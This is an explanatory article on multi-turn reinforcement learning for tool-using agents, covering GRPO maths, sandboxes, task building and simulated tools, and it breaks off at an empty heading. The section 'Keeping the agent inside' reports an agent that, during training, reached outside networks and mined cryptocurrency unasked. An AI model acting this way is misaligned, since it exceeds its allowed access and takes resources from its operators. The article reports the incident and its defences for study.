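# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for tool-using language-model agents

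## How a language model learns from a task of many turns

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The model can only write text, but a program around it, called the harness, can scan that text for commands such as a web search or a database query, run them, and add the results to the text. The model then continues writing from there. A model that works through a task in this way is called a tool-using agent.

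Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a tool-using agent on whole tasks. The model attempts a task, often over dozens of exchanges with its tools, and a checker scores the result, usually only at the end. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of successful attempts more probable and the text of failed ones less probable. The main advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples, is that nobody has to show the model a correct attempt. Good recordings of tool use are hard to obtain at scale, as Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search-R1*. Nobody can compute a gradient through a search engine either, but reinforcement learning doesn't need one because it works from the score alone.

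Suppose a customer-service agent for an online shop has three tools: one looks up an order, one returns the shop's refund policy, and one issues a refund. A customer asks for a refund because her headphones arrived broken. To succeed, the agent must find the order, check that the policy allows a refund, and issue a refund for the right amount. When the attempt ends, a script checks the shop's database and gives a 1 if the correct refund is there and a 0 if it isn't.

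### Response, tool call, observation

The agent's first response might contain some reasoning and then a call to the order tool. The harness stops the model at the end of the call, runs the tool, and appends the order record to the text. The model then continues, perhaps with a call to the policy tool. A turn is one complete response together with what comes back. The environment is everything that responds to the model's actions, including the tools, the database, and the customer if she can reply. A trajectory, or rollout, is the record of one attempt from the instruction to the last turn.

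The search agent of Jin and colleagues uses a simple loop. The model writes until it finishes a search query or a final answer. After a query, the harness extracts the search terms, retrieves passages, and inserts them between two markers. After an answer, it stops. If the model has produced neither, the harness appends a fixed first-person sentence, as though the model had admitted a mistake and proposed to rethink, and lets the model continue. A limit on the number of actions ends attempts that would otherwise run forever.

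The standard formal description is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is the form Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use in their survey of the field. Let $s_t$ be the full state of the environment at turn $t$: every row of the shop's database, plus whatever the customer hasn't mentioned. The agent never receives $s_t$. It receives observations $o_t$, such as one order record, and has to act on the history of what it has written and read since the instruction $x$:

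$$h_t = (x, a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's whole response at turn $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and it gives a probability to each possible next token. $P$ describes how the environment's state changes after an action. The new state includes the tool's latest output, and $O$ selects the part of that state that the agent sees. A finished trajectory $\tau$ receives a terminal reward $R(\tau)$. The goal of training is to raise the average reward over the trajectories that the policy produces, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$.

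Papers define states and actions differently, which can confuse a reader who moves between them. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of partial observability and allows the state to be the interaction history. This is legitimate because the agent observes its full history. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes the environment's reply in the action, which seems odd because the policy does not control that reply.

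*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes two nested processes that define an action differently. In the outer process, an action is a whole response, and in the inner one, it is a single token. Both views are useful because the environment reacts to whole responses, while the model assigns probabilities to tokens. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

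Some formulations also discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per turn. With a single terminal reward, this only makes the reward for a slow success smaller than for a quick one. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the reward for a refund completed on turn 20 would be less than half the reward for one completed on turn three. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, and the formulas below do the same.

### What a single answer does not involve

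In most earlier reinforcement learning for language models, the model received a prompt and wrote one reply, a reward model or a checker scored it, and the episode ended. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the degenerate case of the process above, with a horizon of one. Tokens still follow one another inside the answer, but nothing outside the model influences the next state. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) observes that this state is only the old text with one more token on the end.

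When a model uses tools, text that it did not write enters its context. An order record or a web page can run to thousands of tokens, and these environment tokens may well outnumber the model's own. The model has to condition on them even when they contain an error message or a record for the wrong customer. They can also vary from one attempt to the next. In Frozen Lake, one of the small games that Wang and colleagues train on, the same move from the same square can have different results, so a sensible decision sometimes fails and earns no reward.

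Actions can also change the world. Looking up an order is harmless, but a refund moves money, and calling the same tool again might move it twice. Zhang and colleagues separate actions that acquire information from actions that modify the environment, and a good agent has to gather the information it needs before it modifies anything. Training on single answers gives no practice at this. Zhou and colleagues contrast an agent trained that way, which puts as much as possible into its one reply, with an agent that can ask a question or read a manual first and then give a focused answer. Asking or reading brings no immediate reward and helps only through what the agent does later, so an objective that scores each reply separately doesn't encourage it.

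Attempts at the same task can also vary in length. Wei and colleagues describe a search question that one attempt answers with a single tool call, while another needs several calls to retrieve, filter and refine. A refund might take three turns, or thirty if the agent keeps searching under a misspelt name. Attempts therefore differ in the number of decisions, the number of tokens and the minutes of machine time they use, all of which matter for training.

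### The policy gradient

How can training use a score from the end of a long exchange to update a model's weights when the result also depended on a database and a customer?

The weights affect the average reward only by determining how probable each trajectory is. The gradient of the average reward is therefore a sum over all possible trajectories, where each contributes its reward times the gradient of its probability. There are too many trajectories to compute this sum directly. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the sum equals the average, over trajectories sampled from the policy, of the reward times the gradient of the trajectory's log-probability. We can estimate this average by running the agent repeatedly.

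The logarithm helps a second time. A trajectory's probability is a long product, with a factor for the starting state, a factor for each token the model wrote, and a factor for each change in the environment. Its logarithm is a sum of the same pieces. The starting state and the environment's behaviour do not depend on the model's weights, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. What remains is

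$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j}\big) \right]$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the response at turn $t$. In words: run the agent, and for every token it wrote, move the weights in the direction that makes the token more probable, in proportion to the reward that the whole attempt earned. This estimator has the name REINFORCE and dates from 1992.

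*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes through these steps in full. The environment terms vanish as long as the environment's probabilities don't contain $\theta$, even if the environment includes a search engine whose index changes overnight or a customer who answers at random. An agent trainer therefore needs to be able to run the tools, but doesn't need a mathematical model of them. At one point the paper says the terms vanish because appending a token to a text is deterministic, which is a stricter condition than the argument requires.

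In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, failures contribute nothing at all, and every success pushes up every token in it, however routine the task. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the action taken. This leaves the average gradient as it was: the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so pushing all of them up by the same amount cancels out. Subtracting the reward that one would expect anyway leaves the advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than expected. Shen and colleagues give the exact definition,

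$$A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$$

in which $V$ is the average reward from this point on and $Q$ is the average reward if the agent takes action $a_t$ first. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Neither $Q$ nor $V$ is available in practice, and much of what separates one algorithm from another is how it estimates them.

### GRPO, with four attempts at a refund

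Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a method for training models on mathematics, has a cheap answer. It samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts:

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the order, read the policy, issued the refund | 1 | +1.73 |
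| 2 | Looked up the order and refunded the wrong amount | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Looked up another customer's order and refused the refund | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Looked up the order, read the policy, announced a refund and never issued it | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the population standard deviation, is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

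$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

This gives an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$ for the success and $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$ for each failure. The algorithm then assigns each attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in that attempt. Training therefore lowers the probability of attempt 4's correct lookup and correct reading of the policy, as well as its false announcement. This is a weakness of using one advantage for a whole trajectory.

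The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes of group advantages in general. Shen and colleagues use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of attempts. Software that divides by one less than that number would give +1.50 and −0.50 here. The advantage for a success is still three times the size of the one for a failure, so in a group of four the change acts like a slightly smaller step. In a group of 64, the values differ by less than one per cent.

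The rarity of success matters much more. One success among eight attempts would get +2.65, while three successes among four would get only +0.58 each, and the one failure would get −1.73. If all four attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

For the update itself, the algorithm flattens each trajectory into one long sequence of tokens, with the model's words and the tools' output in the order in which they occurred. Write $y_{i,k}$ for the $k$-th token of attempt $i$. The objective to maximise, in the form that Jin and colleagues use for their search agent, is

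$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{\sum_k m_{i,k}} \sum_{k=1}^{|y_i|} m_{i,k} \min\Big( \rho_{i,k} \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,k}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i \Big) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

with the importance ratio

$$\rho_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k})}$$

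The loss mask $m_{i,k}$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the environment inserted, because the policy did not choose the inserted tokens. Masked tokens stay in the context, and the model still conditions on them when it computes the probability of its own next token.

The mask also appears in the denominator, which is easy to overlook. Suppose attempt 1 contains 1,000 tokens and the model wrote 200 of them. Each of the 200 then carries a weight of 1.73/200. Dividing by the full 1,000 would cut that to a fifth, for no better reason than a wordy order record. (The GRPO formula printed by Wang and colleagues sums over every token of the trajectory and shows no mask.)

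The importance ratio is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that sampled it. If the token that opens the refund call had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it and has 0.11 now, its ratio is 1.1. Generating trajectories takes a lot of compute, so a trainer may want to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data, and the ratio corrects for the difference. But when the two policies drift far apart, the ratios become extreme and the estimate becomes unreliable.

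Clipping limits the damage by removing a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction the update pushes it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, for example, the update pushes up the probability of the refund token in the successful attempt until it reaches 0.12, and beyond that the token's gradient is zero. In a failed attempt, the downward push on the same token stops at 0.08. Clipping restricts movement in only one direction, so if a token from the successful attempt has dropped to 0.05, the update can still raise it. A token's probability can also still pass the limit, because updates to other tokens change the same weights.

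Clipping apparently had no effect in the original mathematics experiment. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update after each round of sampling, and the old and new policies are the same at that point, so every ratio equals 1. Clipping matters when trainers reuse their data or when the data come from a policy that is already some updates old.

The last term penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04 and 64 attempts per question. Jin and colleagues apply the loss mask to this term too.

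GRPO takes its ratio and clip from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually computes the advantage with a critic, a second learned model that predicts the expected future reward from each point in the trajectory. A critic can give every token its own advantage and doesn't need a group of attempts. But it is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the only reward comes at the end.

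### From text games to asynchronous training

Learning to act through text predates today's language models. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presented LSTM-DQN, a recurrent network that read descriptions of a game world and learned from the game's feedback which command to give. *TextWorld* (2018) provided a learning environment for such games. It also noted as a limitation that neither LSTM-DQN nor a competing method of the time conditioned on earlier actions or observations. In the notation above, they used $o_t$ but not $h_t$, so a task like processing a refund would be hard for them.

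In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a real tool, a text browser, for answering questions. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote, taking up to 100 actions per question. It started each step with a fresh context, so its only memory was a written summary of the state. The researchers trained it with PPO on a score from a reward model at the end of each episode, and modern set-ups have the same basic structure.

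Human judges preferred the largest model's answers after reinforcement learning to those of the version trained only by imitation 58% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the imitation model and keeping the one that the reward model ranked highest raised that rate to 68%. Combining the two methods brought no significant benefit, and the team's best system did not use reinforcement learning. These results are limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the reward was a learned estimate of human preference and picking the best of 64 answers uses far more computation on each question.

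In February 2023 Carta and colleagues used PPO to train Flan-T5, a model of 780 million parameters, to move about a grid world described in text. The method scored each of six permitted commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", by its probability under the model and sampled one. A year later Zhou and colleagues let models of up to 7 billion parameters write whole responses. They argued that on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from fresh attempts, waste interaction data that is hard to collect. They instead trained a critic over whole turns, using everything the agent had done so far, and reported needing about a hundredth as much interaction as on-policy methods.

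Most developers of open agents in 2025 instead went back to PPO and GRPO. DeepSeek-R1 had shown that GRPO with automatically checkable rewards could produce strong mathematical reasoning, and several groups investigated whether the same method would work for models that use tools. Jin and colleagues published their search agent in March 2025. They rewarded it only when its final answer exactly matched the reference, with no bonus for correct format. On seven question-answering datasets, they reported average relative gains over existing retrieval baselines of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

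ReTool similarly mixed code execution into the model's reasoning. According to *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model learned from outcomes when and how to call the interpreter.

RAGEN followed in April 2025 with less encouraging results. Wang and colleagues trained small models on games of at most five turns and on a simulated web shop. They found that PPO and GRPO, applied just as they had been to single answers, often made early gains and then collapsed. By then, researchers were again using text games to train language models. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper, used TextWorld. Meanwhile, Zhang and colleagues described learned tool use as a baseline feature of advanced systems, with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 among their examples.

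Much of the work in 2026 concerns training speed. In a synchronous system, the trainer waits for a full batch of attempts before updating the model, so one refund task that takes thirty turns can leave processors idle. An asynchronous system keeps generating attempts during the update. In July, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described most large-scale training as synchronous, but it cited AReaL and ROLL Flash, both from 2025, as systems that separate generation from updating. Tool use strengthens the case for this separation because running tools makes attempts longer and their durations more uneven, as *MintAct* (2026) explains.

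The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a multi-turn system that handles generation, tool execution and scoring separately for each attempt, without waiting for the rest of the batch during the rollout. The system builds on DORA, in which several versions of the policy generate attempts side by side, so that a long attempt can finish without delaying the next update. *DORA* (2026) describes the scheme in more detail.

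The drawback of asynchronous training is staleness, the number of updates the policy has had since the version that produced a trajectory. Asynchrony also suits GRPO poorly, because a group's advantages can't be computed until its slowest attempt finishes. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the group. They sample one attempt per task and take the baseline from the whole batch, so a refund attempt would be compared with attempts at quite different tasks. They report stable training for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with data four updates old, and for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model with data eight updates old. Those figures measure how long training stayed stable, not how well the resulting agent handles a refund.

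## Building an environment that runs real tools

The refund agent can't begin training until someone builds a shop environment with an order table, a refund policy and working tools. The trainer needs a fresh copy of this environment for every attempt.

### What the environment has to supply

The trainer has to be able to restore the database to its starting state between attempts. Suppose the task is to refund a customer. A successful attempt leaves the refund in the database, so an agent starting from there could only do nothing or refund her twice. GRPO makes this requirement stricter because it scores each attempt against others at the same task, and attempts that start from different databases are effectively attempts at different tasks.

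The tools have to execute, so that a refund call writes to the database and a later lookup shows the refund. Parallel attempts must be isolated from one another, or one agent will read an order that another has just altered. Commands and whole attempts need time limits, because a program waiting for input that never comes would otherwise occupy its machine indefinitely. A checker then has to turn the end state into a reward, and the agent must not be able to read or edit the checker. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team training the open-source agent ROME copied the test files into the environment only at the evaluation stage, so the agent never saw them while it worked.

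ROCK, the program that manages ROME's environments, meets these requirements with four operations: "make" creates an environment, "reset" returns it to its default state, "step" sends an action and returns the next state, and "close" releases the machine. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that divides the same life cycle into three stages: preparing the environment, running the agent and scoring the result. Each stage has its own pool of workers because the stages use different resources. Preparation mostly waits for disks and networks, the run mostly waits for the model, and scoring can take a few milliseconds, or several minutes if the checker runs a full test suite. Each stage also has its own error handler, so the trainer receives a well-formed reply even when an attempt fails partway through.

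### Live services, local copies and containers

Training an agent on live services matches deployment most closely, but it is rarely practical. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, safety and privacy among the obstacles, and adds that nobody can reproduce the state of a real service afterwards. A practice refund on a live payment system moves real money. Even a harmless search can return different results to different attempts in the same group, and a provider may block a trainer that sends thousands of requests an hour. ROME's developers removed tasks that depended on outside services with rate limits or address blocking, because the rewards would have been unreliable.

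A local copy of the service avoids most of this. TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under a budget, has six search tools that query a database on the trainer's own machines. The database holds over 3.8 million flight entries and about 9,500 restaurants, which the benchmark's creators collected from real services. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, chose it for their experiments because a query costs nothing and returns quickly. The agent can only meet what the copy contains, however, and a frozen flight table never sells out. (A language model can also imitate the service, which removes the need to build a working copy.)

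An environment for code and terminal work has to reproduce a computer, which software can do almost exactly. A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and runs it in isolation, but shares the host's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so it is more strongly isolated but usually takes longer to start. People call either one a sandbox when they use it to confine an agent.

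| | Cost of an attempt | Delay | Repeatability | Closeness to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Fees, plus any harm the action does | Network delay and rate limits | Poor | Highest |
| Local copy of a service | Close to nothing once it exists | Very short | Exact, if the data stay fixed | Limited to what the copy contains |
| Container or virtual machine | Processor, memory and disk for the whole attempt | Start-up time, then a short delay per command | High, if the image fixes every software version | High for code, low for outside services |

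*Sandman* (2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of coding agents, or about 25,000 per run. That averages fewer than three per second, but requests come in bursts because many attempts start at the same moment. In a test burst of 10,000 requests, Sandman delivered every sandbox within 308 seconds, while a tuned configuration of agent-sandbox, an open-source alternative, took 547 seconds.

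Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool, gives each attempt its own virtual machine. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these machines and can schedule more than 500 per second. This rate is not directly comparable with Amazon's, because scheduling a machine is only one step in getting it ready. Cursor can also snapshot a machine's files and memory mid-attempt, which lets it recover expensive attempts after a training job fails.

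Once a sandbox is running, every command adds a small delay. Amazon measured a median of 2.0 milliseconds for a command that does nothing, compared with 14.3 for agent-sandbox and 203.5 for another open-source system, OpenSandbox. The slowest of the three would add about six seconds to an attempt with 30 commands. That is small compared with a rollout stage that can last hundreds of seconds, but the delay would matter more for an agent that issues hundreds of commands. *Orchard* (2026) ran 1,000 sandboxes in parallel through creation, four commands each and deletion in 26 seconds. All these measurements come from the builders of the systems.

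*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down the delay for a workload that clones a code repository, inspects it, runs commands and resets. In lightweight containers, most of the time went to the agent's actions and the task's own setup. Systems with stronger isolation or heavier management software spent more time starting up and becoming ready. A long attempt spreads this start-up time over many commands, so strong isolation adds proportionally less delay to long tasks than to short ones.

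Instead of using containers, *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) unpacks a cached copy of the repository and confines the agent with the operating system's own isolation functions. Preparation took much less time than with containers, even when all the environments started in parallel.

### Ten thousand tasks from old bug reports

An engineer can write one task by hand, such as processing a refund, but reinforcement learning needs thousands of different tasks, each with a working environment and a checker. Public code repositories contain much of the material needed to build them. Users file issues to report bugs or request features, and programmers respond with pull requests, which propose changes to the code. An issue and its matching pull request provide a problem and a known solution, often with tests.

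Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University built more than 10,000 environments from such pairs for their model GLM-5 (*GLM-5*, 2026). They first filtered the pairs with rules and a language model to keep genuine, well-written issues. They then sorted the issues into bug fixes, new features, refactoring and other types. They also added any requirement that the tests enforced but the issue left out, because otherwise an agent could solve the stated problem correctly and still fail the tests.

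A pipeline based on a framework called RepoLaunch then worked out how to install each repository, built an environment and generated the commands that run its tests. Test programs report their results in many formats, so a language model wrote a small parser for each. The pipeline used the parsed results to pick out two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the known solution is in place, so passing them is evidence that a change solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after, and they catch a change that breaks something else. A refund checker similarly needs to check that the right refund is in the database at the end and that everybody else's orders are unchanged.

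The finished collection covers thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Zhipu and Tsinghua added several thousand terminal tasks by a different method. A language model drafted tasks from real examples, and an agent turned each draft into a container with instructions and tests. Another agent then refined the result and looked for shortcuts that would let a model pass without doing the work. More than 90% of the container images built correctly, but a container that builds can still include a test that accepts wrong answers.

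Other terminal tasks came from web pages about code. The agent that wrote each task also ran the validation script on it and revised the task until it passed. This takes few resources and catches broken tasks, but an agent that misunderstood its source page could write a task and a test that contain the same mistake.

ROME's developers used a separate reviewer to guard against this. It ran a reference solution to confirm that the task was solvable, and an independent language model then looked for requirements that the tests didn't cover and for wrong solutions that would pass. The developers assembled about 60,000 candidate tasks for reinforcement learning and kept about 2,000, selecting for moderate difficulty and removing unstable environments and mismatched tests. The number of environments is therefore a poor guide to how many a trainer can use at a given stage. Li and colleagues note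 that there are several established ways to check that a synthetic environment is correct, but far less work on measuring its diversity, complexity or fidelity to the real environment.

### Training in the harness that users will have

An agent learns the details of its training harness along with the task. If the refund agent trained with a lookup tool that needs only an order number, but the shop deployed it with one that also requires the customer's email address, the agent would start its real conversations with failed calls. Differences between training and deployment in how tool results are worded, or in how the harness shortens a long history, can do similar damage and are harder to notice.

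Cursor dealt with this by training Composer 2, its coding model, in the same harness as its product, with equivalent tools and prompts. Some of the product's tools, such as semantic code search, depend on services outside the sandbox. For training, Cursor runs a "shadow" copy of its production backend so the agent can use those tools without accessing the systems that serve customers.

Cursor's training environment deliberately differs from production in some ways. Cursor checks tool arguments more strictly in training to encourage precise calls, and removes certain tools to make the model easier to steer.

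ROME's developers reached the same goal by running the deployed harness inside the environment and intercepting its requests to the model. The harness assembles the prompt exactly as it would for a user, and the training system only generates the reply. If they had copied the harness into the training software, they would have had to rewrite the copy after every change to the product.

Familiarity with Cursor's harness may explain part of Composer 2's improvement over the open model it started from, Kimi K2.5, on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug-fixing tasks. In that harness, Kimi K2.5 scores 65.1 and Composer 2 scores 73.7. Kimi's developers report 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, although other differences between the two test set-ups may also explain the gap between its two scores. On Cursor's private benchmark of real coding sessions, the improvement from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 is much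 larger, from 36.0 to 61.3. Cursor also trained the model on a large amount of additional code before reinforcement learning, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a matched harness.

### When the tools fail

Real tools time out and return errors, and sandboxes crash. Wu and colleagues tested how much failure training can tolerate. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner and made each tool call fail with a fixed probability between 0 and 10%. A failed call returned a message that the tool was not available. They then tested the trained models in an environment without failures, so any drop in performance had to come from what the models had learned.

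The final success rate changed only slightly at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the success rate dropped clearly, along with every other measure. The researchers attribute this to failures stopping the agent from completing good attempts, which left it with too few rewards to learn from.

The rate applies to each call, so long attempts suffer more. If failures are independent, an attempt with $n$ calls meets at least one with probability

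$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the failure rate per call. The example trajectories that the model imitated before reinforcement learning averaged about nine calls. At that length, 37% of attempts would meet a failure at a rate of 5%, and 61% at a rate of 10%. With 30 calls, even the 5% rate would affect 79% of attempts. The 5% threshold therefore holds for one small model on one benchmark and is not a general safety margin.

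Other teams add failures on purpose. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes training with ambiguous instructions and with tools that fail, contradict themselves or return partial results. The developers began with mild disturbances and increased them only when the gap between the model's performance on clean and disturbed versions of the same task was small enough. After this training, the model did about the same or slightly better on standard benchmarks and much better in noisy conditions. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), which mixes clean and disturbed attempts and also raises the difficulty gradually, likewise reports gains in both standard and noisy settings.

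These findings don't necessarily conflict with the TravelPlanner result. Wu and colleagues kept the failure rate fixed throughout training and tested only in clean conditions, where skill at handling errors doesn't help. The gradual schedule may explain the better results elsewhere, but the models and the kinds of noise also differ.

Training should include the failures that agents will meet in deployment. A crash of the training cluster's own sandbox teaches the agent nothing useful, and if the attempt receives a reward of 0, the update makes good actions less likely. ROME's developers discard attempts with temporary interface failures, inconsistent tool responses or repeated illegal tool calls, and immediately start a replacement from the same initial state with the current policy. In their analysis, such attempts were the main source of harmful training data and could cause training to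 collapse.

Discarding can introduce a bias of its own. Let $k(\tau)$ be the probability that the trainer keeps trajectory $\tau$. Training on the kept attempts, with their average reward as the baseline, no longer raises the plain average reward but

$$J_{\mathrm{kept}}(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)\,k(\tau)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[k(\tau)]}$$

If crashes happen at random, $k$ is the same for every trajectory and cancels out, but it no longer does when the agent's behaviour affects the chance of a crash.

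Suppose the refund agent has two ways to find an order. A direct lookup never crashes and leads to a correct refund 60% of the time. Exporting the entire order table crashes the sandbox half the time and leads to a correct refund in 80% of the remaining attempts, so it succeeds only 40% of the time overall. After the trainer discards the crashed attempts, exporting appears to succeed 80% of the time, and training will favour it.

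The length of an attempt causes a milder form of the problem. If each call has a 1% chance of an unrelated fault, 97% of three-call attempts survive but only 74% of thirty-call attempts do. The surviving data will underrepresent long attempts at hard cases.

The rule on illegal calls is especially questionable. Unlike most temporary interface failures, repeated illegal calls are the model's own mistakes. When the trainer discards an attempt, the model receives no penalty for it, so reinforcement learning loses its most direct way to discourage these calls. The gain in stability may still justify the rule, as the ROME paper argues.

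GLM-5's developers record why each attempt failed and exclude only those in which the environment crashed. This keeps the model's ordinary mistakes in the data, but the log has to show whether a sandbox crashed by itself or because the agent overloaded it.

Removing attempts also leaves gaps in GRPO's comparison groups. If more than half of a group survives, GLM-5's developers fill the gaps by repeating valid attempts. Otherwise, they drop the whole group. Suppose attempt 3 of the four refund attempts in the previous section crashed, leaving rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Repeating the success gives two copies with an advantage of +1 each, while repeating a failure leaves one success with an advantage of +1.73. Averaged over the group of four, the push towards the successful attempt is 0.50 in the first case and 0.43 in the second, so the choice has little effect on the success. It affects the failures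 more, because a repeated failure counts twice as much as the other one.

### Keeping the agent inside

Isolation also has to protect everything outside the environment from the agent. During ROME's training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

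The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the cluster's processors to mine cryptocurrency. No task had asked for either action, and neither helped complete one. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning with free use of tools, but an account of incidents can't establish that cause without a comparison. The training metrics gave no warning. In response, the team added tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of safe solutions, to the later training data.

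Safety training helps, but the sandbox has to contain the agent even when that training fails. Its controls belong outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change them, and operators have to monitor network traffic separately from the reward. ROCK sets a network policy for each sandbox. ProRL Agent runs its containers without administrator rights on the host and can block all their network access. A coding agent that has to install packages or search the web needs a connection, so Cursor sends all internet traffic from its sandboxes through a proxy that enforces detailed rules on each request and removes sensitive headers.

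## Replacing tools and users with simulations

A sandbox can only run a tool that the trainer has as a working program. The shop's outside payment provider won't share its software, and the customer is a person, so there is no program to run. A language model can simulate either one. It reads a description of the tool or person, the history of the attempt and the agent's latest action, and writes a plausible reply.

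Simulations avoid the cost, risk and poor repeatability of live services. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, add that most real environments offer only a small, fixed set of tasks. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, stress that without simulation, engineers must build tools, interfaces and a reward function for each new environment. Other training methods, such as CM2, also use simulated tools.

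### One simulated call

Suppose the refund agent has found the order for the broken headphones, which cost 60 dollars. The simulator's stored state $s_t$ lists the order as delivered, with 60 dollars refundable and an empty refund log. The agent's action $a_t$ is a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount. From the state, the action and a description of the tool $c_t$, the simulating model $f_\phi$ predicts an observation and a list of changes:

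$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, \hat{\Delta}_t) = f_\phi(s_t, a_t, c_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Apply}(s_t, \hat{\Delta}_t)$$

The hats mark predictions, and "Apply" writes the changes into the stored state. The agent reads only the observation, which might be "Refund of 60 dollars issued". The state could come out like this:

| Field | Before the call | Correct result | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
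| Order status | Delivered | Refunded | Refunded |
| Refundable amount | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Refund log | Empty | One entry | Empty |

The reply is exactly right, but the state is wrong in two places. A second refund call would now succeed, and nothing the agent has read reveals the problem.

Many simulators don't store a state. In Simia-RL, the training method of Li and colleagues, the simulator is OpenAI's o4-mini model, which receives the tool specifications, the reply format, one example attempt and the history so far. The state is only implicit in that text. In one of their examples, an agent requests an airline customer's profile, which the prompt doesn't contain. The simulator takes the booking from the history and fills in the other fields with plausible data. This works as long as every later reply is consistent with the invented data.

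### Tools, customers and scores

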